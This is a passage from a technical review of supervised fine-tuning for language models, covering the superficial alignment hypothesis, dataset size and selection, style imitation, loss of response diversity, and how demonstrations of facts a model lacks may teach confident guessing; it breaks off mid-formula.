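For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

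These percentages probably understate the effect of fine-tuning, because the base model always continued the chat model's text and because one wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

Lin and colleagues also tried using a prompt instead of fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts instructions and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all, before the user's prompt. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while Mistral's own fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below the chat version's 4.47. The team warned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning.

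URIAL did less well in later tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations marked out of 10, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* Llama 3 8B scored 5.75 with URIAL, and the official fine-tuned version scored 7.86. The official version also had other kinds of training, so the gap doesn't measure the value of demonstrations alone.

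The same researchers compared the two methods more fairly by using identical examples, between 3 and 4,000 of them, either in the prompt or as SFT data. With high-quality examples, the methods did almost equally well on the first turn, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. A base Mistral model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, as long as it used URIAL's settings for choosing tokens. URIAL itself raised this only to 7.00. This supports the hypothesis at least for ordinary questions, since the base model could already answer many of them reasonably well.

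### When preference and skill disagree

Most of this evidence concerns how much people or models like a response. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead measured skills with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks, and tested them on mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions.

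Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, for example, doubling the data would multiply the score by about 1.15. A model at 40% would reach 46%, and another doubling would bring it to 53%. Each new example adds less than the one before, but the curve has no obvious stopping point.

The team also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or SubQA (questions that combine two facts). GPT-4o compared the models' responses using LIMA's instructions for judges.

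| Test | Measure | LIMA's data | Task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K | Judge's preference | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | Correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| SubQA | Judge's preference | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong more often, so a developer who used preference alone to decide when a mathematics dataset was large enough could stop far too early. Preference and accuracy did agree on SubQA.

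Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of several thousand. This is strong evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough for any task. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates new abilities, because the extra examples might only help the model more reliably use what it already knows.

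### How much information does fine-tuning add?

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a more exact version of the hypothesis. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use a pretrained model for free:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given model θ

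The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Prompting and fine-tuning can therefore be compared by their length in bits. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks.

This holds strongly for GSM8K. The three pretrained models in the study initially answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems correctly. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Longer programs added little. In response to the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this result to argue that a model can reach a good score with very little added information and still need much more to reach the best score.

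This seems the right way to reconcile the two sets of results, but the researchers don't fix how short a program or how high a score must be, so the hypothesis is a matter of degree and hard to refute. Their results are also consistent with large gains from later training. The best score they could get on GSM8K from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4% after pretraining alone and 82.8% after its developers' full post-training. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test, since that post-training included GSM8K's training problems.

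Whether the original hypothesis holds therefore depends on what one measures. If the aim is a response that people like, the model already has most of what it needs before fine-tuning, and about a thousand demonstrations may be enough. But the claim that fine-tuning teaches mainly format is too strong when the aim is the highest score on a difficult task.

### Why open recipes now use millions

By 2025 the best-documented open models used far more demonstrations than Llama 2. Tülu 3, a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, was an early example. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a version with 939,104 prompts for the institute's 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that the SFT set for the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, has 2,152,112 examples, or 1,944,341 after removing those with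 missing or invalid messages.

| Model | Year | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 12,725 |
| LIMA | 2023 | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 27,540 |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 13B | 2025 | 939,104 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 2,152,112 |

These datasets have grown partly because they teach many skills at once. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of the Olmo 3 set, which includes about 302,000 examples from WildChat (a collection of real users' conversations), 228,000 for using software tools, 186,000 for programming in Python, and 137,000 for following precise instructions. If scores on each skill improve with more data, as Raghavendra and colleagues found, a developer who wants a model to have all these skills needs a large number of examples in total.

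The separate SFT set for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering is even more uneven. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 753,000 mathematics examples and 467,000 Python examples for the 7B model, but only 290 about the model's identity. A few hundred examples are apparently enough to teach a model its name, but the developers didn't think so few would be enough for mathematics. The totals overstate the number of different tasks because some of the sets repeat a prompt with several responses.

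Coding agents, which fix software problems over many steps, also benefit from large sets. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained such an agent on up to 60,000 samples. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.2% with no training to 57.8%, and its average number of turns fell from about 115 to 94. The gains began to flatten beyond 48,000 samples.

The size of a published dataset is still weak evidence that a model needs every example in it. A developer who uses models to write responses pays little for another hundred thousand, and may find it easier to include them than to prove that they don't help. Llama 2's developers had a much stronger reason to stop adding examples because they were paying people to write them.

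### Small sets of worked reasoning

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples to train a reasoning model, which writes out a long solution before it answers. Developers had at first assumed that teaching this would take a great many examples. The model scored 57.1% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for schools, and 94.8% on MATH, a larger set of competition problems. Earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5% and 59.2%.

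Ye and colleagues offered an explanation much like the superficial alignment hypothesis. If a model has learned the necessary mathematics in pretraining, a few detailed solutions can show it how to use that knowledge, provided it has room to write long answers. They point out that Llama 3 was pretrained on about 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical text, roughly twice as much as Llama 2 was pretrained on across all subjects.

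Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite another 2025 project, s1 by Muennighoff and colleagues, as evidence that adapting a model takes little data. But the number of examples is not the only difference in LIMO's comparison with larger datasets. LIMO's solutions demonstrate long deliberation, which those in the earlier training sets may not. LIMO also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, so the model had seen many demonstrations besides LIMO's 817.

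Later work found that more data still helps. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained on seven successively larger datasets, starting with 18,000 mathematics and 18,000 programming examples. Adding 15,000 to 20,000 new prompts of either kind gave noticeable gains. Extra responses can also help without new problems. In the last step, the researchers added more responses per prompt while keeping the number of prompts about the same, and the score on the 2025 AIME rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

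Small sets may also need a large model to work well. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, notes that the smallest SFT sets work best with larger models. *LIMR* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could be a particularly good choice for smaller models with limited data. In its experiments, reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on all 8,523.

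LIMO's result is best read as evidence of how much a strong model can already do. It is useful to anyone with little data, but it doesn't mean that a developer with 100,000 good solutions should discard most of them.

### Choosing examples automatically

A small dataset can take a lot of work to select. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used models for most of the filtering. They removed problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then problems that stronger reasoning models solved too often. Finally, they sampled the rest to balance subjects and difficulty. The review of test-time scaling describes a further step, used to select solutions for a version with 800 examples. Three reasoning models wrote solutions to 2,125 problems, and the team kept the best solution to each problem, then the 800 highest-ranked problem-solution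 pairs.

Selecting examples this way can improve results, but adding more data may improve them more. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) used a program to find training problems similar to the hardest questions in its test. A model trained on about 1,000 of them averaged 33.6% on those questions, compared with 28.4% for a model trained on 1,000 random problems. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 2,000 problems gave a larger gain, about 7 points. The selected set also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the test questions to choose it.

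The benefit of careful selection may shrink as models improve. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared LIMO's data with data it classed as low quality. In one comparison, a model trained on LIMO's data scored 58.8% on MATH and one trained on the other data scored 44.2%, but both averaged 3.3% over two years of AIME. The differences were smaller with more capable models.

These methods mostly select for difficulty, relevance or quality. Others try to keep a dataset varied. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, describe three of them:

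- CaR groups prompts with similar meanings, ranks the examples in each group, and keeps the best.
- MoDS turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and picks examples whose embeddings are far apart.
- InsTag has a language model label each prompt with several tags, such as its topic and the user's intention, and covers as many tags as possible.

CaR and InsTag define variety differently. CaR groups prompts by overall meaning, so it might treat ten questions about cooking as one topic. InsTag uses tags, which could distinguish a request for a recipe from a request for a shopping list or an explanation of why bread rises.

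### Which kinds of variety predict performance?

Li and colleagues tested these ideas by training hundreds of models. They collected 117,000 prompts and used one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, to write new responses to all of them, which kept quality fairly even. They built datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples from this pool, ranging from very uniform to as varied as each method allowed. They mostly fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, and scored each model against one trained on 10,000 random examples, where 50 points meant equal performance.

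They measured variety in three ways: by the number of topics, the number of tags, and the number of different tokens of medium frequency. They left out very common tokens, which carry little meaning, and very rare ones, which are often names or typing errors. Applying each measure to either the prompts or the responses gave six strategies. The fitted lines for prompts imply these changes in score between the least and most varied datasets:

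| What varied in the prompts | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

At every dataset size, covering more tags helped more than covering more topics. The effect was smaller in larger datasets, perhaps because even a fairly uniform set of 30,000 examples covers many of the tasks in the pool. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the dataset with the most varied topics may not be as varied overall as the one with the most varied tags.

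More varied tokens in the prompts made the models worse. Unusual words don't necessarily bring new kinds of request, and the team suspects that models also benefit from seeing the same instruction words repeatedly. More varied tokens in the responses improved the models and gave the largest gains of the six strategies.

The researchers also checked whether six standard measures of a finished dataset could predict the model's score. For prompts, the best predictor was Self-BLEU, which measures how much each prompt's wording overlaps with the rest. Its correlation with the score was 0.42, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Measures of the responses predicted the score better, particularly average length, which had a correlation of 0.73.

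The study's main results call for caution because the model that wrote all the responses also judged those results, so a fine-tuned model could gain points by resembling the judge. In the team's checks, switching from GPT-4 Turbo to this judge reversed only 8% of verdicts, but GPT-4 Turbo might share some of its biases.

For a developer with room for 10,000 examples, tags look like the most useful of these guides to choosing prompts. But a developer can't use tags to find a kind of request that is missing from the whole pool, as conversations were missing from LIMA's first 1,000 examples. To look for such gaps, a developer can list the kinds of requests users will make and check that each one appears in the data.

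## What does a model copy from the manner of its demonstrations?

A model learns the tone, format and length of its demonstrations along with their content, because the SFT loss treats the tokens of a greeting or a bullet point just like those of a fact. For example, one writer may explain how to boil an egg in a single sentence, while another gives the same advice with a greeting, a heading and five numbered steps. The model would learn a different style from each. It probably learns style faster than facts, because a dataset may begin thousands of responses with a greeting but give the boiling time of an egg only once.

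### Tone and format

Zhou and colleagues wanted the responses in LIMA's training data to sound alike. They wrote 200 themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, and edited text from other sources to match. For example, they changed wikiHow's usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". They also filtered Stack Exchange answers by length and use of the first person to keep the style consistent. They report that the consistent format generally improved performance in preliminary experiments, perhaps because acknowledging the question helps the model begin to reason. They give no figures, so this is closer to practical experience than to an experimental result.

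In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test. They distinguished two ways responses can be consistent. One is linguistic form, which covers sentence structure, punctuation, layout and words such as "however". The other is instructional surprisal, which is how unexpected the content is given the prompt. For example, when asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 Turbo predictably suggests merge sort or quicksort, while a person may suggest the notoriously slow Stooge sort.

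The team took human responses to 944 programming questions and 407 of LIMA's prompts, then made two more versions of each. In one, a chat model reworded the human response but kept its meaning, which changed the form and left the surprisal much the same. In the other, the chat model answered the prompt directly. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each version. GPT-4 scored the training data for correctness.

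| Training responses | Correctness, programming data | Programming problems solved | Correctness, LIMA data | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.70 | 26.6% | 4.14 | 1.9% |
| Reworded by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.70 | 29.8% | 4.00 | 3.6% |
| Direct from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.45 | 31.0% | 4.16 | 5.7% |
| Direct from Llama 2 13B | 1.70 | 26.4% | 3.48 | 6.2% |

Rewording alone helped on both kinds of task, which is good evidence that manner matters even when the content stays the same. It is weaker evidence that consistency matters, because rewording also replaced many human styles with a chatbot's. On LIMA's prompts, rewording made function word use only slightly more uniform (the standard deviation fell from 20.5 to 18.4), yet the win rate almost doubled. A cleaner test would include responses by one human writer with a consistent style.

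Li and colleagues conclude that consistent style can't make up for seriously poor content. Their programming results support this, since the responses from Llama 2 13B were the least correct and produced the weakest model. But on LIMA's general prompts, Llama 2 13B's responses were also the least correct, and the model trained on them had the highest win rate in the table. The difference may be due to how success was measured. Programs had to pass tests, while responses to the general prompts were judged by Llama 3 70B, which may rate responses higher when they resemble those of an earlier Llama.

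The team also trained a program to pick consistent examples from large datasets. In the best case, a model trained on 0.7% of the data matched or beat one trained on all of it. The program learned to rank direct responses above reworded ones and reworded ones above human ones, so it may partly be selecting for text that resembles a chatbot's.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) held the prompts, the amount of data and the training recipe fixed and changed only the text of the responses. The three models trained on the target style learned to be brief, with under 1.3% of their responses reaching the length limit, compared with 55–75% for the other models. Their scores also shifted on measures the training hadn't targeted. Comparisons with models trained on neutral responses suggest that the style itself caused these shifts, though on one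 measure a single model's shift from the original was not significant under a stricter statistical test. A developer who changes only the house style should still rerun tests that don't measure style.

### Choosing demonstrations by length

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) chose demonstrations by length alone. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca, a machine-generated set of 52,000. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to those of a model trained on LIMA's data in 46.3% of comparisons and judged them worse in 28.3%. The new model also beat one trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated highest. Most of the long responses had a rating of 3.5 out of 5, below the 4.5 cutoff used in an earlier project.

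Models that act as judges tend to favour long responses, so the result could have been an illusion. The team checked this in several ways:

- They compared lengths. The model trained on LIMA's data wrote responses about as long as the new model's, so length can't explain why it lost.
- They stopped models trained on other Alpaca data from ending a response before the 150th token, which made the lengths similar. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model, still preferred the new model.
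- They used prompts to even out the lengths of responses from Mistral models, for example by asking for a set number of paragraphs. The model trained on long responses won again, with an average of 184 tokens to its rival's 197.
- They asked people to ignore length and compare the new model with one trained on all of Alpaca. The new model won 71.0% of 425 judgments.

The second check is weak because a model forced to continue past its natural end will often pad. The prompts are a fairer method. The human result is harder to interpret because the rival's responses were much shorter, and people can't easily ignore length when they credit detail.

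AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares each response with GPT-4 Turbo's, gives a better idea of what the judges liked.

| Training data for Llama 2 7B | Examples | Length of the model's responses (all of Alpaca = 1) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 52,000 | 1.0 | 2.74% |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.74% |
| Longest Alpaca responses | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.16% |
| Longest Alpaca responses, rewritten | 1,000 | 3.0 | 6.00% |

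Responses became three times as long with less than half a point of improvement. Rewriting the demonstrations nearly doubled the win rate, although the model's responses became slightly shorter. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the rewriting by listing each response's faults and then producing a better version with the same content, sometimes adding detail or bullet points. Organisation and detail therefore seem to have influenced the judge far more than length did.

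The gain in accuracy was smaller. The base model averaged 53.1% on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Training on the longest responses added about one point, while LIMA's data raised the average to 55.9% and the rewritten responses raised it to 56.4%. So the model trained on the longest responses scored lower than LIMA's, even though GPT-4 preferred its answers. Its large win over LIMA mostly reflects what judges like to read, but length is still a useful way to find detailed demonstrations in a collection like Alpaca, where many responses are very short.

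A model doesn't adopt the average length of its demonstrations either. LIMA's demonstrations were more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca responses, but the models trained on each set wrote about the same amount. The likely reason is that LIMA's longest responses are wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions. A model copies frequencies among comparable prompts, so these articles shouldn't lengthen its answers to unrelated prompts, such as a request for a synonym.

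### Style without skill

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that a model can copy the manner of its demonstrations while learning almost none of the skill behind them. At the time, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's responses, and some said the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The team collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 responses from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

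About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends.

But scores on factual questions fell. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20%, the imitation model 15% and ChatGPT 31%. With 7 billion parameters, the score fell from 17% to 10%. Adding more of ChatGPT's responses to the training data didn't improve general knowledge or programming, but starting from a larger base model did.

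The team compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's to see what the models had learned. They also compared ChatGPT's responses with a second set it generated for the same prompts, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely a model could match it.

| Measure | Base model | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
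| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The models picked up the authoritative tone first and nearly matched ChatGPT's use of lists by the end. In one example, a user asks how one machine-learning method improves on another. The imitation model gives an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT does, but its explanation is completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can judge the answer by little besides its tone and layout.

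The drop on Natural Questions overstates how much the models forgot, because the test requires an exact match with a short answer and training on chat teaches a model to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect such a mismatch. Still, the models did not improve on any of the benchmarks, so the raters' impressions were misleading. Raghavendra and colleagues later found the same discrepancy in mathematics.

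Imitation worked better when the target was narrow. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the larger model's score from 20% to 27% and the smaller one's from 17% to 22%. Some of the gain may again come from practice with the format. Still, a developer who wants one specific ability can evidently get more from a few thousand relevant responses than from a much larger set of general chat.

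Later work on distillation has narrowed the 2023 conclusion. Zhao and colleagues responded to it by pointing out that their 1,000 rewritten examples improved both judges' preferences and benchmark scores. Larger gains have come from worked solutions in mathematics, such as those used to train AceReason-Nemotron 1.1. A worked solution shows every step, and a strong base model can already do many of them. A chatbot's answer to a factual question often gives only the conclusion, so a model that doesn't know the fact can learn little from it except how such answers sound.

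The newer projects also start from much stronger models, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from showing the steps. The 2023 result is still a good warning about training a weak model on general chat, but it doesn't show that a student model can never learn skills from another model's text.

### Why one response per prompt narrows variety

Fine-tuned models often give nearly the same response again and again. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) includes three stories that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote about the only person who remembers yesterday. All three begin "I woke up to an eerie silence".

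This may seem surprising, since a model trained with the SFT loss should reproduce the variety in its data. But most datasets give only one response to each prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a name for a ginger cat and the only demonstration is "Marmalade". The loss on this example is

L = −log p(Marmalade)

The loss falls to zero only when the model says "Marmalade" every time. "Rusty" would be just as good an answer, but training on this example does nothing to keep its probability from falling.

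On the first pass through the data, other examples limit the effect. The model may see a black cat called Soot and a grey one called Pebble, and learn that cats can have many names. With more passes, it can learn which name goes with which cat, and greater certainty keeps lowering the loss. Small datasets often get many passes. InstructGPT was trained for 16 passes over its demonstrations and LIMA for 15, though Zhou and colleagues used versions of LIMA saved between the fifth and tenth passes.

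Now suppose the dataset has four responses to the prompt: Marmalade, Rusty, Biscuit and Clementine. The average loss is

L = −¼ × [log p(Marmalade) + log p(Rusty) + log p(Biscuit) + log p(Clementine)]

L is lowest, at 1.386, when the model gives each of the four names a probability of 25%. If the model gave Marmalade 70% and the other names 10% each, L would be 1.816, and training would lower Marmalade's probability. With k equally common responses, the best-fitting model gives each a probability of 1/k, however many passes it makes over the data.

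The derivation covers only prompts in the dataset, so we need experiments to find out whether a model that has become too sure about cats will also become too sure about dogs.

### How much variety does SFT remove?

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models on Alpaca and had each write several responses to new prompts. Some prompts were stories to continue and others were short instructions. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, here the overlap in words and phrases among responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower scores mean more variety. The table also includes TOFU, a loss they designed to preserve variety.

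| Model | Stories, before | Stories, SFT | Stories, TOFU | Instructions, before | Instructions, SFT | Instructions, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 12.7 | 31.5 | 44.9 | 24.1 |
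| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 17.6 | 46.6 | 21.8 |

Ordinary SFT roughly doubled the overlap on stories for most models and more than tripled it on instructions for several. Qwen 3 was the exception on stories. It had already been through other training, and before SFT it kept reasoning aloud instead of continuing the story.

Some of the lost variety was of no use to users, because base models often wander off the subject and bad responses can differ in many ways. Another loss function in the study reduced Mistral's overlap on stories to 3.7, but a judge model rated its quality only 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. TOFU brought the overlap on stories close to the base model's while quality stayed at 4.6, compared with 4.8 after ordinary SFT. A model can therefore evidently learn to follow instructions well without losing so much variety.

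Klypa and Cherednichenko blame the narrowing on two things: SFT neglects rare patterns in the demonstrations, and it makes the model forget some of what it learned in pretraining. TOFU addresses both by changing how strongly each demonstrated token affects the model. The push on the token's score is no longer proportional to 1 − p, as in ordinary SFT, but to

g(p) × (1 − p̂)

The method computes p̂, a sharpened version of p, by raising every token's probability to the power 1/β, where β is between 0 and 1, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.5 and two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the sharpened values are 0.94 and 0.06. When the likelier token is the demonstrated one, 1 − p̂ is 0.06 instead of the usual 0.2. Training on that token weakens sooner, so the other token keeps more of its probability.

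The other factor gives more weight to tokens the model finds unlikely:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ − 1) × log p

With γ = 2, g is about 0.03 when p is 0.9 and 1.22 when p is 0.1. The loss therefore gives more weight to rare but apt phrases in the demonstrations, but also to rare mistakes, so it is a riskier choice for data that nobody has checked carefully.

The two-cause explanation is plausible but not proven. A loss aimed at forgetting and one aimed at rare patterns each increased variety when used alone, but both could have done so by making the models less certain in general.

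More variety can also mean lower accuracy on a single try. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sampled several solutions to each problem in GSM8K. The model found at least one correct answer to 88.0% of the problems after training with TOFU, compared with 81.7% after ordinary SFT. But the average share of correct solutions was 46.8% with TOFU and 60.1% with ordinary SFT. TOFU therefore helps a system that can check many attempts, but a user who sees only the first attempt will get a correct answer less often.

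### Adding variety to the demonstrations

Sahu and colleagues changed the data instead of the loss. They had a base model and its chat version jointly write three responses to each of 4,000 writing prompts from the Tülu 3 dataset. The chat model supplied punctuation and easily predicted words, and the base model chose words where many continuations were possible. They then put markers around the base model's passages and fine-tuned chat models on the responses, which taught the models to insert the markers themselves and write more freely between them.

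They measured variety in two main ways. One compares the meanings of stories through their embeddings. For the other, a language model reduces each story to a diagram of its characters, places and events, then estimates how many changes would turn one diagram into another. This second measure ignores differences of wording that leave the plot the same. Another model scored quality from 1 to 5. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

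| Training | Difference in meaning | Difference in plot | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat version | 0.309 | 0.366 | 3.69 | 3.99 |
| New data, without markers | 0.444 | 0.523 | 3.43 | 3.42 |
| New data, with markers | 0.458 | 0.545 | 3.55 | 3.39 |

Most of the added variety came from the data. The markers contributed only a little more, though they made a bigger difference for some other models. Across all five models in the study, training with markers made the plots differ more but reduced coherence and relevance, so the team's claim to have kept quality intact is too strong. A separate measure of writing quality rose for four of the models and fell for the largest version of Qwen 3.

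Three students compared sets of five stories from each version of Llama on 50 prompts. They judged the new version more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the diversity result was not statistically significant. They disagreed so much about quality that the team left those judgments out.

Variety may also help at a later stage of training. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) note in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* that reinforcement learning often narrows responses too, and a model that tries only one approach to a problem has little to learn from. Sahu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen 3 8B with the same reinforcement learning in mathematics. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the ordinary version improved from 43.2% to 43.8% and the more varied one from 42.8% to 47.8%. On MATH, which is closer to the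 training problems, both improved by 3.5 points.

Neither study compares one response per prompt with several while holding everything else fixed, so the derivation is still the best reason to write several. Sahu and colleagues also trained on about 200 story prompts with ten responses each, but this worked less well than the same amount of data from Tülu 3, which had three responses per prompt. The prompts differed in kind as well as number, but a developer with a fixed budget probably shouldn't pay for extra responses if that means having far fewer prompts.

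### What to keep constant and what to vary

A style guide should settle anything users would find odd if it changed between replies, such as the assistant's formality, spelling and way of expressing doubt. It can also set rules for format, but these should depend on the request. For example, if writers always use a numbered list for instructions with several steps and never for simple questions, the model can learn when to use one. If the choice depends on which writer took the prompt, the model can only learn to use lists some of the time.

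Length should depend on the request for the same reason. A minimum word count is a poor rule because it teaches the model to pad its answer to every question that needs only a sentence. Writers should also vary their openings, or leave them out. The acknowledgments that open LIMA's responses may have helped the model, but a user who asks ten questions will soon tire of having each one acknowledged.

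Where many answers would be good, the ideas themselves should vary. Suppose the prompt asks for the first sentence of a story about a lighthouse. Three demonstrations might be:

> The keeper had been dead for three days before anyone wondered who was lighting the lamp.

> Mum bought the lighthouse because it was cheaper than a flat in Leeds.

> Every ship that passed that winter reported a different colour of light.

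Three rewordings of the first sentence would also score as varied on a measure of word overlap, but they would teach the model only one idea. Training methods that aim for diversity can have the same problem. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared several and found that one, DARLING, lengthened the average response from 261 tokens to 410 and doubled the use of lists, and that much of the change was in style rather than content. A reviewer can catch repeated ideas in demonstrations by summarising each response in a few words and rejecting any whose summary matches another's.

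Factual prompts allow less freedom. Three responses about soft-boiled eggs can explain the timing differently, but they should agree on six minutes.

A developer who is unsure about a style rule can test it before asking writers to follow it. One way is to keep the users' messages the same, have a model rewrite the assistant's side in each style, and fine-tune a copy of the same model on each version. *PersonaFactory* (2026) did this with 100,000 conversations per version, though a first trial could be much smaller. The comparison should include some questions with known answers, and the rest should go to judges who know the subject well enough to notice a confident mistake.

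## What happens when a demonstration states facts the model does not know?

An accurate demonstration can still teach a model to make things up, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture reported by The Decoder. He pictured a pretrained model as a web of stored facts that fine-tuning teaches it to use in answers. If a demonstration gives the genre of Star Wars and the model has already stored "sci-fi", it learns to answer from its stored facts. If a demonstration names the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model has no record of *Solo*, it learns to produce a title anyway.

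Conversely, if a writer puts "I'm not sure" where the model knows the answer, the model learns to withhold it. Leo Gao had described both problems in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021); behavior cloning is another name for learning from demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), Goldberg retold Schulman's argument at length and stressed that writers can't avoid the problem by being careful, because they don't know what the model knows. He expected the same problem when one model learns from another's responses, since the two have stored different facts. This may partly explain why the models Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's responses got worse at factual questions.

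If the argument is right, the best response to a prompt depends partly on which model will learn from it.

### One question, two models

Suppose a user asks where Edith Marlowe, an invented Victorian botanist, was born. The writer looks her up and answers, "Edith Marlowe was born in Whitby." Model A's pretraining data included several pages about her, and the model assigns "Whitby" a probability of 90%. Model B, whose pretraining data didn't mention her, assigns "Whitby" 0.5% and spreads the rest over other towns.

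For A, the loss on the town's name is 0.105, so the demonstration mostly teaches the manner of answering. For B, the loss is 5.298, and the update is much larger. B can reduce the loss by memorising this one birthplace, which will rarely be useful, or by learning to answer questions about birthplaces with a plausible town, stated without hedging. That habit lowers the loss on every similar example, and it carries over to questions about people who aren't in the data.

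Gao's essay puts this in a formula. Let x be the prompt, y the response and h a fact that the writer knew and the model doesn't. A model that reproduces the writers' responses as well as it can has

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(y | x, h) × p(h | x)

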